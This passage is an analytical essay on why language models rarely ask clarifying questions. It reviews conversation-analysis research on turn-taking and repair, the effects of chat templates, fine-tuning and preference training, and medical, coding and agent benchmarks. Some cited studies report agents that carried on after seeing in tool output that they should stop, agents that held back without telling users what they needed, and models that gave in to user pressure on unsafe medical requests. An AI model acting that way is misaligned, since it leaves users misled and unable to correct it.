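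Handler and colleagues infer that models respond to signs of danger but fail to detect missing information when a problem looks harmless. However, a model had to ask for more information to pass a low-risk question, but only had to send the patient for care to pass an urgent one. It could pass the urgent questions by recommending the emergency department every time, without detecting that anything was missing.

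The low-risk figures also depend on how much a clarifying question would have helped. In one case, a patient mentioned only recurrent hand tremors. Grok 3 listed possible causes, gave some interim advice and recommended a follow-up visit. The reply counted as premature and met few of the physicians' criteria, although a patient might find it useful and could still reply with more details. The basic prompt may also have raised the rates, since it included an instruction to give a "clear, direct, and clinically appropriate response". GPT-5.4 assigned the labels used in the main results, including those for its own replies. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled the replies independently, and its labels agreed fairly well with GPT-5.4's.

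The safety prompt lowered the HealthBench rates by only 4 to 8 points. It told models to recommend immediate care in emergencies and to express uncertainty when they lacked information, but not to ask for that information. With this prompt, Grok 3 answered the patient with tremors by recommending an examination and explaining when to seek emergency care. The reply scored far better, but the improvement came from referring the patient elsewhere. The prompt did not make models needlessly cautious. When questions had enough context, they asked for more or referred the patient 3.5% of the time with either prompt.

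The adversarial requests led to more premature answers than the ordinary ones, and even with the safety prompt, every model failed on at least half of them. In many of these requests, the user pressed for something unsafe, such as sending home the child with probable appendicitis, and the right response was often to refuse. The results therefore measure how models handle pressure from a user more than whether they ask when a fact is missing.

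### Premature answers without a conversation

The multiple-choice test bears most directly on turn-taking pressure because it involves no conversation. The model received one exam question at a time and filled in a form, where it could leave the choice blank and give a reason. Half of the questions had the right option removed. On those, models chose a wrong option about 70% of the time, both for US licensing questions and for questions from African medical schools. They did well on the intact questions, so lack of medical knowledge explains only a minority of these errors.

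Models can therefore answer prematurely even without a dialogue format. A broader version of the hypothesis could still hold, in which models learn to fill any space meant for an answer, whether in a chat or on a form. Exam questions almost always include a right option, so a model trained on many of them would probably treat one of the options as right. The instructions may have added to this by telling the model to pick the best answer or abstain, since one of four wrong options can still be the best.

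The task also differs from the football question because the description of the patient was complete and the list of options was faulty. The model had nobody to ask and needed no further facts, so the test measures willingness to abstain, which may have different causes from willingness to ask.

Instructions had more effect here than on HealthBench. With the safety prompt, which required models to abstain unless they were highly confident, the average rate of wrong choices fell from about 70% to 48%. For four of the five models, accuracy on intact questions fell by only about one point. Grok 3 improved the most, from 75% to 29% on the licensing questions, but it also lost more accuracy when a right option was available. The other four could evidently have abstained more often with the basic prompt and lost little accuracy, which suggests that part of the failure was a readiness to answer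 that an explicit rule could reduce.

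## What human conversation expects of the person whose turn it is

The first claim in the turn-taking hypothesis is that models pick up this readiness to answer from human conversation. The findings of conversation analysts, who study recordings of everyday talk in fine detail, support only part of this claim. People expect someone who is asked a question to respond, but the response can be another question.

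### Why an answer is due

*A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson, 1974) describes how people settle who speaks next. Whenever a speaker reaches a point where the turn could end, three rules apply in order. If the speaker has chosen someone, for example by asking them a question, that person has the right and the duty to speak. If the speaker has chosen nobody, whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the speaker may go on. A question typed to a chat model has only one possible recipient, so the model is in the position of the person chosen to speak.

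These rules determine who speaks but not what they say. Sacks and colleagues contrast conversation with debates, where the order of turns also determines which one is the rebuttal. The expectation of an answer comes from the way people pair utterances. Schegloff and Sacks (1973) called these adjacency pairs in *Opening up Closings*. *Conversation Structure* (Kruijff-Korbayová, 2005) summarises a pair as two neighbouring utterances by different speakers, in a fixed order, where the type of the first determines the type of the second. A greeting calls for a greeting, and a question calls for an answer.

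Schegloff (1968), in *Sequencing in Conversational Openings*, explained what happens when the second half of an exchange is missing. Countless things are missing from a conversation at any moment, but after a question people notice that the answer is missing. He called such an answer "officially absent". His main evidence came from summonses, such as calling someone's name. A person who calls "Dick" has good reason to call again if nobody replies, but not after a reply.

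People also respond fast. Stivers, Enfield and colleagues (2009), in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation*, timed replies to yes-or-no questions in ten languages. According to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the gap averaged 208 milliseconds, with language averages ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* explains that people must start planning a reply while the other person is still talking, because finding and encoding a word takes more than 600 milliseconds. Some communities take longer to reply. In Garrwa, an Australian Aboriginal language, the gap between question and answer averaged 750 milliseconds in the 62 cases that *Expanded transition spaces* mentions.

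People also expect certain replies, such as acceptance after an offer or compliance after a request. Analysts call the expected reply "preferred", a term that describes how conversation usually runs and is unrelated to the raters' preferences used in training. In the study by Stivers and colleagues, replies that confirmed what the questioner had suggested came faster than replies that denied it. *Whose turn is it anyway?* notes that listeners may therefore take a silence as a sign of an unwelcome reply. *Never Say No … How the Brain Interprets the Pregnant Pause in Conversation* opens with a Toronto council member asking the mayor, Rob Ford, whether he had bought illegal drugs in the last two years. Ford said "Yes I have" after eight seconds, and news reports gave the pause as much attention as the admission.

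These expectations seem to favour an immediate answer that goes along with the request. Asking a question back takes time, and a delay can look like the start of a refusal. But it is not obvious how time pressure would affect a chat model, because written text does not record gaps of a fifth of a second and a chat user cannot hear the model hesitate. The preference for going along with a request could carry over, because it shows in the words people use.

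### Why a question is allowed

A person who is asked a question can ask another before answering, but the answer is still due. In an example from Schegloff, one person asks, "Have you seen Jim yet?" The other responds, "Oh is he in town?", learns that Jim arrived yesterday, and only then says no. Everyone still hears that "no" as the answer to the first question. *Repair* describes the inserted question as pausing the current exchange and opening a smaller one inside it. A reply to a summons, however, has to come immediately to count as a reply.

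Many inserted questions deal with trouble in hearing or understanding. Conversation analysts call fixing such trouble "repair", and it can override the rule that the first person to start gets the turn. In one recording that Sacks and colleagues transcribed, a visitor remarks that the place looks different. One listener begins, "Ya have to see all our new", and another starts noticeably later with "It does?" The first listener gives way, which Sacks and colleagues take as evidence that problems of understanding have priority.

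People hesitate before asking for clarification. Kendrick (2015), in *The intersection of turn-taking and repair*, compared 169 turns that initiated repair, such as "What?" or "Who?", with 169 replies to yes-or-no questions from the same English recordings. The replies most often came after about 300 milliseconds and the repair turns after about 700. Some people seemed to use the extra time to search for what they had missed. One man asked "Buy some what" and then supplied "lemonade" himself. Others raised their eyebrows, or looked at the speaker and gave them a chance to rephrase without being asked. Kendrick concludes that repair takes priority over other turns and so is not under the usual pressure to be fast. The delay also suggests that people first try to manage without a question, which is sensible when a moment's thought may be enough.

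Even so, repair is frequent. Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages from eight language families, including Argentine Sign Language. They found 2,053 cases in which a listener prompted the speaker to fix something, an average of one every 1.4 minutes. In 95% of cases, the next prompt came within about four minutes.

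One repair every 1.4 minutes is not a high rate per turn, however. If a turn lasts about two seconds and a gap 0.2 seconds, people take around 38 turns in that time, so between 2% and 3% of turns initiate repair. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the people in the recordings also ate, cooked and fell silent, and so took fewer turns. Noise and overlapping talk caused some of the repairs, and those would not arise in writing. A chat model that asked a question in only a few percent of its replies would therefore not be far from the human rate. But people ask when they have a problem, and an overall rate cannot show whether a model does the same.

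### One exchange, turn by turn

One of Kendrick's transcripts shows how someone who is asked a question can ask one back before answering. Two men, Rich and Tom, have been talking about who lives in Rich's building in a retirement community. When the conversation lapses, Rich looks at his empty coffee cup and says "Well", as if about to leave. Talking over him, Tom asks, "That's in building A?"

Tom's question obliges Rich to speak, and the expected answer is yes or no. But "that" refers to a topic the two had dropped, and Rich was talking when the question began. He looks down, turns to Tom and watches him for about 0.8 seconds. Tom could use the pause to rephrase but does not. After nearly 1.3 seconds, Rich says, "Pardon?"

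Rich's "Pardon?" fulfils his duty to respond and passes the turn back to Tom, but it does not tell Tom whether Rich missed the words or did not know what "that" meant. Instead of repeating himself, Tom deals with both possibilities by asking, "What building are you in?" This question avoids the vague "that" and makes sense without the earlier topic.

Rich replies, "Yeah: I'm on the second floor A building." The "yeah" does not fit the question Tom has just asked, since "what building" is not a yes-or-no question. It fits the original question, which was evidently still unanswered. The rest of the reply fits the new version. Asking a question back took two short turns, and Tom got the information he wanted.

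### Grounding and shared effort

The psychologists Herbert Clark and Edward Schaefer offered a general account of such exchanges in 1989. People in a conversation build up common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they take each other to share. To add something to it, one person has to present it and the other has to give some evidence of having understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. This process is called grounding. Tom presented a question, Rich signalled with "Pardon?" that he had not yet understood it, and his final reply showed that he had.

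A direct answer can serve as a grounding act too. If Rich had guessed wrong about what Tom meant, his answer might have revealed the mistake, and Tom could have corrected him. This works only if the person who asked can recognise a wrong guess, and someone asking for Clay Matthews's career total usually can't.

Clark and another psychologist, Susan Brennan, connected grounding with the principle of least collaborative effort, according to which people try to keep down the total work for both parties and not just their own. Dingemanse and colleagues tested this idea with the three main ways of initiating repair that they found in every language:

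| Type | Example | Average length in characters | What the speaker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | 3.7 | Usually repeat the whole utterance |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | 10.4 | Repeat or clarify one part |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | 13.0 | Usually just confirm |

Listeners tended to ask for clarification as specifically as they could, even though always saying "Huh?" would have taken them less effort. The estimated probability of an open request like "Huh?" was 39% ordinarily but 78% when noise had interfered, presumably because a listener who has missed everything can't point to a particular part. If a first request failed, the next was usually more specific. The listener's question and the speaker's fix together were on average no longer than the utterance they repaired.

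By this standard, "Do you mean soccer?" is a better clarifying question than "Can you give more details?", because the user can answer it with one word. But asking a question doesn't always minimise the combined effort of both parties. Clark and Brennan held that this depends on the medium. In a chat, the model can produce a long answer in seconds while the user has to read and type, so a guess that is easy to correct may take less work overall.

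### What real chat logs show

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) looks for grounding acts in real conversations with models, taken from WildChat and from logs of Bing Chat, a Microsoft service built on OpenAI's models. It compares these with dialogues from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays the assistant and another the user. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn. Its labels agreed reasonably well with those of three of the researchers, who had at first often disagreed about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up.

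| Share of that party's turns | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant goes beyond the request | 45% | 5% |
| User corrects a misunderstanding | 18% | 3% |
| User rephrases a request | 5% | 4% |

The paper's abstract reports that models were three times less likely than humans to initiate clarification. That figure compares models (2%) with their users (6%). The people who played the assistant also clarified in only 2% of their turns, so the comparison does not show that models clarify less than people in the same role. The users' 6% also includes cases where they cleared up a misunderstanding unprompted, which need not involve asking a question.

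The gap in follow-ups is larger. Users of chat models made 15.6 times as many follow-ups as the models did, while people talking to human assistants made only 1.7 times as many as the assistants did. Roles matter here too, because users are there to ask for more, and a request like "Can you make it longer?" counts as a follow-up. Still, the difference in ratios suggests that human assistants were much readier to ask for further information. Any follow-up that asked for a missing fact would also count as a clarifying question. The tasks may explain part of the difference, since an assistant booking a restaurant table has to ask about the day and the number of guests. Shaikh and colleagues caution that differences between the datasets make direct comparisons difficult.

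Corrections are better evidence that the models asked too little. Users corrected a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a model but in 3% with a human assistant. In WildChat, users signalled a problem of this kind in 12% of opening messages (with a previous attempt, for instance), and in 30% of messages that followed one signalling a problem. A difficult request can cause trouble throughout a conversation, so this increase does not establish that one misunderstanding causes the next.

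The researchers then built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests from WildChat. They trained a model to predict from a request alone whether the user would go on to correct, clarify or follow up, and kept the requests it predicted confidently and correctly. A tested model should ask when one of these is predicted and answer when none is. Models took the right initiative in 2% of the cases that called for it and correctly held back in 96% of the others. Their average score was 23%, about what a model that never asked would get.

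Some of the requests clearly need a clarifying question. "I need to remove a heart" could concern surgery, a photograph or a social media post. Other requests are less clear cases. The benchmark expects a clarification for "Blackburn rovers vs West Bromwich albion prediction", but the user's meaning is clear, and the model more likely lacked current information about the teams. The predictions are also based on how users reacted to older OpenAI models. The 2% figure therefore confirms that models rarely take the initiative, but it does not measure how often they fail to ask a question that would have helped.

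### What a model could learn by imitation

A model that imitated human conversation well would still respond when its turn came, but sometimes with a question. It would ask mainly when it had trouble understanding, and it would return to the original request afterwards. Human norms alone therefore do not explain why models answer requests that they can recognise as ambiguous.

Imitation could still contribute indirectly. People reply with a question in a small share of their turns, so a model could match most human replies while hardly ever asking. Friends and relatives also know a lot about each other, so a request that would puzzle a stranger may be clear to them. A model that copied their confident replies without having their knowledge would be guessing. Written sources may teach asking less well than speech does, since *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that people there often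 initiate repair but often leave it uncompleted. None of these studies tested whether such patterns in the training text affect how often a model asks.

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) found models 77.5% less likely than people to produce grounding acts in the same dialogues. If models simply reproduced human habits, a model that took over a person's side of a dialogue should ask about as often as that person did. Something other than the human example must explain the gap, whether it is the non-conversational text in the training data, the chat format or the later stages of training.

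## What the dialogue format teaches a model

The chat format could help explain why models ask questions less often than people do in the same dialogues, because it determines when a model has to write and which text the model learns to imitate. However, models also fail to ask when they can think in private or take many steps before reporting back, even though those settings should weaken any pressure from the format to answer right away.

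### From a conversation to a training example

The markers that divide a conversation into turns follow a fixed pattern called a chat template. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical one, in which one marker introduces the user's message, another introduces the reply, and a third ends the reply.

Supervised fine-tuning usually teaches the model only from the assistant's text. For a request *x* and a reply with tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the last of which is the end marker, training lowers the quantity

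−Σₜ log p(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading everything before it. The sum covers the tokens of the reply but not those of the request. The model therefore gets no practice at predicting what a user will write, including what a user would write in response to a question.

Many examples also stop after one reply. Alpaca, an early training collection, consisted of 52,000 pairs of an instruction and a response. If one pair answered the football question with "Do you mean soccer or American football?", the model would learn to imitate that reply like any other, but the example would end before the user chose a sport and got the right answer. People writing one-reply examples also have only that reply in which to be helpful, so they probably tend to write answers rather than questions. A longer example would show the model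 how to use the user's choice, but it still wouldn't credit the question for the better answer, because fine-tuning measures only how well the model predicts each token.

Even if some training examples contain questions, the model may ask almost none in use. Suppose 10% of the training replies to ambiguous requests are questions, and the model learns this proportion exactly. Developers often make output less random by lowering the temperature, a setting *T* that raises each probability to the power 1/*T* before rescaling. If the first token determines whether the model asks or answers, the chance of a question at *T* = 0.5 is 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.9²), or about 1%. At *T* = 0 the model always takes the most likely option, so it never asks.

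Very little training gives a model the habit of answering. Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned two small pretrained models on 1,030 replies with the instructions left blank, so the training data didn't show what the replies responded to. The Llama 2 version won 43% of comparisons against a model trained on the full pairs, where 50% would mean equal quality. The pretrained model without this training won 2%. Llama 2 trained only on maths solutions or poems still won about 23%. The blank-instruction method worked almost as well when the turn markers had the neutral labels A and B.

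A marker therefore seems to get its effect from the text that follows it in training. If that text is nearly always a finished answer, the model will probably produce one whenever the marker appears. Hewitt and colleagues did not test this, because they did not count clarifying questions. In experiments by Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning alone did not change how often models produced grounding acts, which is some evidence against blaming this stage of training.

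### A turn the model cannot pass up

Rich's pause before "Pardon?" gave Tom a chance to rephrase. A chat model can't pause like this, because everything it writes for the user during its turn is part of its reply. It could produce the end marker immediately, but the user would see a blank message, and the model would not run again until the user sent another one. If a user splits a request over two messages, the model answers the first without knowing that another is coming.

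The format rules out waiting but not asking, so any preference for answers has to come from somewhere else, such as the example replies.

Some speech systems can wait. *An LLM Is All You Need* (2026) contrasts turn-based voice assistants, which reply once the user has finished, with full-duplex systems, which listen and speak at the same time. *Chronological Thinking in Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Language Models* (2025) explains that most full-duplex models keep producing a token that stands for silence while the user talks. They produce a different marker when they start their own turn, so developers can train them to stay silent at the right moments.

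A full-duplex model can also acknowledge the user with a brief "mm-hm" without taking the turn. Züfle, Polák and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Backchannels in Streamable Full-duplex Models*, note that developers rarely build this in explicitly. They added a small component that predicts when an acknowledgment is due and makes the model produce it.

When people want an assistant to speak depends on the setting. In *DUPLEXGEN*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 248 people a user's words a few at a time and asked them at each point whether an assistant should keep listening, acknowledge the user or take the turn. Participants favoured acknowledgments more in cooperative settings such as tutoring, and taking the turn more in competitive ones such as negotiation.

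A model that has the option to wait may not use it well. *DuplexSLA* (2026) reports that open full-duplex models without targeted training do very badly when the user only pauses. The option also does not seem to make models ask more. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) compared full-duplex speech models with Qwen3 8B, the text model that two of them are built on. On one task, the text models asked in 68% to 90% of runs and the speech models in 16% to 39%.

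If having to fill a turn were the main obstacle to asking, the speech models should have asked more often than the text models. But the comparison is not a clean test, because speech training may also have weakened the models' ability to use what they know in a live exchange, which is the paper's interpretation of the gap. The text models also had an extra instruction to treat the exchange as a short conversation and to keep replies brief.

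### What the model expects the user to do next

If a model rarely sees what follows a reply during training, it may be poor at predicting how a user would react. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026) tested this with 11 open models in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*. After each model answered a question, the researchers added the marker that opens the user's turn and let the model continue. A language model judged whether the continuation was a genuine follow-up, meaning it reacted to something specific in the conversation. Its judgments matched those of human annotators about 90% of the time.

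At temperature 0, genuine follow-ups were rare on most of the benchmark questions. Five of the eight Qwen3.5 models produced none on school maths problems. The largest solved 97% of these problems but produced follow-ups for only 0.8%. Raising the temperature to 1 increased Qwen3.5 27B's follow-up rate from 0% to 22%. That model could write follow-ups, but they were rarely its most likely continuation. Similarly, a question with a 10% probability never appears at temperature 0.

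A low rate of genuine follow-ups is not obviously a failure here, because a user who has just received the answer to a maths problem may have nothing to add. A real user might well move on to a new problem, which the study did not count. This exclusion had little effect on the results, since the models seldom wrote new problems. The Qwen models copied the user's original request in 79% of their turns, and the gpt-oss models mostly repeated the assistant's reply.

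In a variation more relevant to clarifying questions, the researchers added a general question, such as "What do you think?", to the end of the assistant's reply. On a test of instruction following, this raised the follow-up rate of gpt-oss-120B from 1% to 26%. Qwen3.5 27B produced no genuine follow-ups, and in 94% of cases it wrote exactly the same user turn as it had without the question. This does not show that poor prediction stops models from asking, because a model could ask a useful question without being able to predict the answer.

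The researchers also trained Qwen3.5 2B to collaborate over several turns, using about 5,000 examples they built from 200 maths problems. They trained one version to imitate example replies and the other by reinforcement learning, with rewards that depended on how the conversation went. Both versions were trained only on the assistant's turns. The table gives accuracy on school maths, then the rate of genuine follow-ups, both in percent.

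| Version | Maths accuracy | Instruction following | Expert science questions | Health conversations | Other conversations (Coval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the extra training | 62.9 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 36.7 | 19.4 |
| Imitation | 40.3 | 48.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 | 45.2 |
| Reinforcement | 67.4 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 46.5 | 29.0 |

Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that the training data is one cause of the low rates. The imitation version is weak evidence for this because it lost more than a third of its maths accuracy and may have changed in many ways. The reinforcement version is stronger evidence because it improved on every measure. But the experiment used one small model and had no control version with the same amount of training on single replies.

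The researchers also consider whether the chat template is the cause. The marker that closes the assistant's turn might signal that the conversation is over, so the model starts a new one. The Qwen models' habit of copying the original request fits this explanation. But the researchers point out that all the Qwen models share a template, yet their follow-up rates ranged from 0% to 13% across model sizes and tests. Cutting off the end of the assistant's reply also raised GLM-4.7's rate on maths problems from 1% to 55%. The template is therefore not the only cause, but it could still be one, because every condition in the study used a template.

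*Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also supports the view that training shapes conversational habits. It compared four chat models that different developers had made from the same Llama model. The models replied to each other's forum posts, and software found hedging words in 16% to 40% of replies, depending on the model and its partner. Two versions of Tülu 3 hedged at almost the same rates, although one had been through an extra stage of reinforcement learning.

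The study is only indirect evidence about whether models ask clarifying questions, because hedging is not a request for information. Each model used its own template, so the study does not separate the template's effect from that of the rest of the training. The study also measured repair, which is closer to clarification, but its repair detector agreed with a language-model judge barely more often than chance would predict.

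### The same model with and without the template

No published experiment seems to have compared how often the same model asks clarifying questions about the same ambiguous requests with and without a chat template. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, ran a similar experiment on models' disclaimers about themselves, such as "I'm just an AI", using eight pretrained models and the chat versions made from them. On questions that invited the models to talk about themselves, disclaimers appeared in 12% of the pretrained models' replies, 36% of the chat models' replies without the template, and 53% with it. Further training thus accounted for 24 points of the increase and the template for 17.

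In three of the chat models, Maczan also found a pattern of internal activity associated with disclaimers. Adding this pattern without the template raised the disclaimer rate to at least the level seen with the template. The template evidently cues a behavior the model already has, at least for disclaimers.

The chat template can affect behaviour unrelated to dialogue. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), fourteen models wrote more varied metaphors about time without their templates. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports that applying the template lowered the maths accuracy of all six models tested. An experiment on clarification would therefore have to check that any change in how often a model asks questions was not part of a broader change in its output.

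Maczan's design would suit such an experiment. Researchers could give ambiguous and clear questions to a pretrained model, to its chat version as plain text, and to its chat version with the template. A pretrained model that reads a bare question may continue with more questions instead of replying, so researchers could write each plain-text request as part of a transcript between two named people to show who speaks next.

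If removing the template led the chat model to ask for clarification on more of the ambiguous questions, but no more of the clear ones, the template would be suppressing useful questions. If the model seldom asked with or without the template, its habit of answering would not depend on the template being present, though the format could still have contributed to the habit during training. Repeating the test with neutral labels such as A and B would show whether an effect came from the particular markers or from any division into turns.

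### Thinking before replying

Many recent models write private reasoning before they reply. This should weaken the pressure to answer at once, because the model can consider several readings of the request before it writes anything for the user, but the turn still has to end in a reply.

*ClarifyCodeBench* tested whether reasoning leads models to ask more questions, using 419 programming problems with one to three details deleted from each. The model could ask one question at a time, for up to six rounds, or write the program. If a question matched a deleted detail, the model received that detail. Otherwise, it was told that the point was not ambiguous. Recovering every deleted detail would have taken an average of 1.65 questions per problem.

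| Model | Questions per problem | Correct programs, details deleted | Correct programs, complete problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 1.26 | 27.2% | 35.0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.46 | 27.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

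The paper concludes that reasoning helps models write correct code more than it helps them clarify, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the only model it reports both with and without reasoning. With reasoning, Claude asked slightly fewer questions and did a little better on complete problems. All the scores for complete problems match multiples of 1.25%, which suggests a sample of 80. If so, Claude solved only one more problem with reasoning, which is weak evidence that reasoning improved its code.

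Some of the missing questions may have been unnecessary. In one of the paper's examples, the deletion removed a statement that a stack of cards would never be empty. The remaining text described a stack of 100 cards and allowed at most 100 removals, so the reader could work this out. The model's program failed because it started with an empty stack. In another example, the deletion removed a sample answer, but the task was still to find the shortest palindrome, and the model produced a longer one. A clarifying question would not necessarily have prevented these careless errors.

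There is some evidence that reasoning can make models ask more questions. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025), an older Llama model asked 276 questions by default and 303 or 327, depending on the prompt, when made to reason first. These totals don't show how many questions were useful. But reasoning models were also among those that lost accuracy when instructions arrived in pieces.

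A model may also use private reasoning to settle an ambiguity that the user could have resolved. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) compared a model before and after training in clarification, with people answering its questions. After training, the model wrote about 1,550 fewer tokens of private reasoning per round and about 130 more tokens of visible text. This fits the idea that a good question can replace a lot of guessing, although the training could have shortened the reasoning for other reasons.

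### Agents that take many steps

An agent can search files, consult a database or run a program before it reports to the user. This gives it many chances to notice a problem, and it can sometimes find the missing fact without asking anyone. If models answered too early mainly because they had to reply immediately, agents should be much better than chat models at stopping when they lack information.

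The paired tasks in AGENTABSTAIN suggest that agents can fail to stop even when they have the information and opportunity to do so. On average, the 17 agents handled 81% of the complete tasks correctly, but stopped properly on only 59% of the versions where they should have refused or asked. In some of these versions, the problem came to light only while the agent was working. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already seen the evidence in a tool's output but carried on.

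The results for each type of problem are more informative about asking. On tasks where an agent could do the complete version, the agents stopped on average 63% of the time when a necessary detail was missing, 48% when the requested action was ambiguous, and 78% when they lacked a suitable tool. An agent often cannot continue without the right tool, but it can pick one reading of an ambiguous instruction and finish the job. Liu and colleagues also found that in 18% of all the runs that called for stopping, the agent held back but never clearly refused or asked, so the user would not know what it needed.

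*AM-Bench* (2026) likewise found that agents seldom asked for clarification when a task's constraints were unclear, such as which data the agent could access or change. It advises users to state these limits before assigning the task.

Data from real use looks somewhat better. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted it in 7.1%, figures apparently taken from Anthropic's chart.

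This does not show that Claude Code asks at the right moments. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, so a complex task probably involves more steps per turn and more chances to ask. The number of questions per step might not rise at all. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the figures. Claude also classified the reasons for its own stops, and attributed 35% to offering a choice between approaches and only 13% to clarifying vague or incomplete requests.

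Anthropic trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, so the rate reflects deliberate training as well as the freedom to take many steps. But for its chat product, Anthropic told Claude to try to address even an ambiguous query before asking for clarification. This guidance appeared in a 2025 version of its *system prompts*, the standing instructions Claude receives before each conversation. Claude may therefore be following that instruction when it guesses in a chat.

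## Whether raters and reward models mark questions down

Anthropic gave a written instruction to try answering first, but training could also teach a model this habit unintentionally. That would require raters to prefer answers over clarifying questions, and training on their choices to make models ask less. Human raters seem to have only a slight and inconsistent preference for answers. Models used as raters seem to have a stronger one, though the tests are few and small. It is less certain than the founding study suggests that training on such preferences reduces clarifying questions.

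### The founding study

In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh and colleagues compared models with people in the same conversations. They took 100 text conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. At each turn by the supporter, teacher, or persuader, they gave a model the real conversation up to that point and had it write the next message. GPT-4 then labelled each message, human or machine, as a clarification, a follow-up question, an acknowledgment, or none of these.

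In one lesson, a student said that leading their class was like being a president or mayor. The teacher asked, "Oh, like a head girl?" GPT-3.5, writing in the teacher's place, praised the student and said that leading a class is a big responsibility. That reply would suit almost any kind of class leader, so it doesn't show whether the model understood.

GPT-3.5 produced 77.5% fewer grounding acts than the people did, an average of the reported declines for follow-ups (64.3%), acknowledgments (83.4%) and clarifications (84.8%). The rates in the paper's table imply smaller declines for follow-ups and acknowledgments, about 48% and 76% on average across the three collections. In the lessons, GPT-3.5 asked follow-ups in 11.6% of its turns and the teachers in 12.0%. The table better supports the gap in clarifications. Teachers clarified in 3.8% of their turns and GPT-3.5 in 0.6%, and in the other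 two collections GPT-3.5 never clarified.

### What preference training changed

OpenAI's models are closed, so Shaikh and colleagues looked for the cause by putting Mistral 7B, an open model, through the usual stages of training. They saved ten versions during supervised fine-tuning and ten more during direct preference optimization, and had every version write the supporter's turns in the emotional support conversations. For each kind of grounding act, they measured how well the model's timing matched the human supporter's:

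κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of turns on which the model and the person agreed about whether to use the act, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The paper multiplies κ by 100, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 100 means perfect agreement. A model that asks as often as people do, but at random moments, scores about 0.

Supervised fine-tuning had no consistent effect on agreement. During preference optimization, agreement fell as training went on, with correlations of −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgments and −0.78 for clarifications. These correlations measure how steadily agreement fell, not how far, and they come from successive versions of a single model. Preference optimization also began from the fine-tuned version with the highest agreement, so part of the decline may be regression to the mean.

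The researchers also tested Llama 7B models from a public collection whose preference data came from real people. Some were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) and others with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model. The table gives the percentage of supporter turns containing each act, then the agreement score for clarifications.

| Version | Follow-ups | Acknowledgments | Clarifications | Agreement on clarifications |
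|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human supporters | 27.9 | 12.9 | 3.05 | 48 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 20.0 | 12.1 | 0.47 | 12 |
| Mistral, then DPO | 16.0 | 19.1 | 0.93 | 10 |
| Llama, pretrained only | 15.6 | 15.3 | 3.01 | 14 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 15.2 | 16.7 | 2.24 | 14 |
| Llama, then DPO | 11.2 | 16.1 | 2.11 | 5 |
| Llama, then PPO | 12.1 | 14.1 | 2.58 | 7 |

Mistral's clarification rate doubled after preference training. Acknowledgments rose too, so the share of its turns with any grounding act went up from 33% to 36%. This appears to conflict with the paper's abstract, which reports that preference training reduces grounding acts. For the Llama models, the paper reports that PPO lowered the rate of grounding acts by an average of 7%, with follow-ups down 20%, acknowledgments down 16%, and clarifications up 15%.

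The scores also rest on very few clarifications. The percentages are consistent with about 860 supporter turns, in which people clarified 26 times, the fine-tuned Mistral 4 times and the preference-trained Mistral 8 times. On those counts, both Mistral versions would have matched a person twice, and agreement would have fallen only because the preference-trained version asked four more questions at moments when the person had not. The larger drop for the Llama models, from 14 to 5 or 7, would be a fall from about four matches to about two. The human score of 48 comes from a small side study with four clarifications.

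The evidence on follow-ups is better, because they fell by 20% to 26% in all three comparisons and are common enough for the drop to be meaningful. Follow-ups can also draw out information that could change the advice, as when someone says their friends are upset about their new job and a supporter asks, "Are you happy about the new position?" Preference training therefore seems to make models ask for less information, at least in emotional support. Whether it also makes them less likely to clarify an unclear message is still unknown.

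The pretrained Llama model clarified about as often as people did, though mostly at different moments. This is weak evidence that learning to predict human text does not by itself suppress clarifying questions, since it comes from one model and one kind of conversation.

### What people choose

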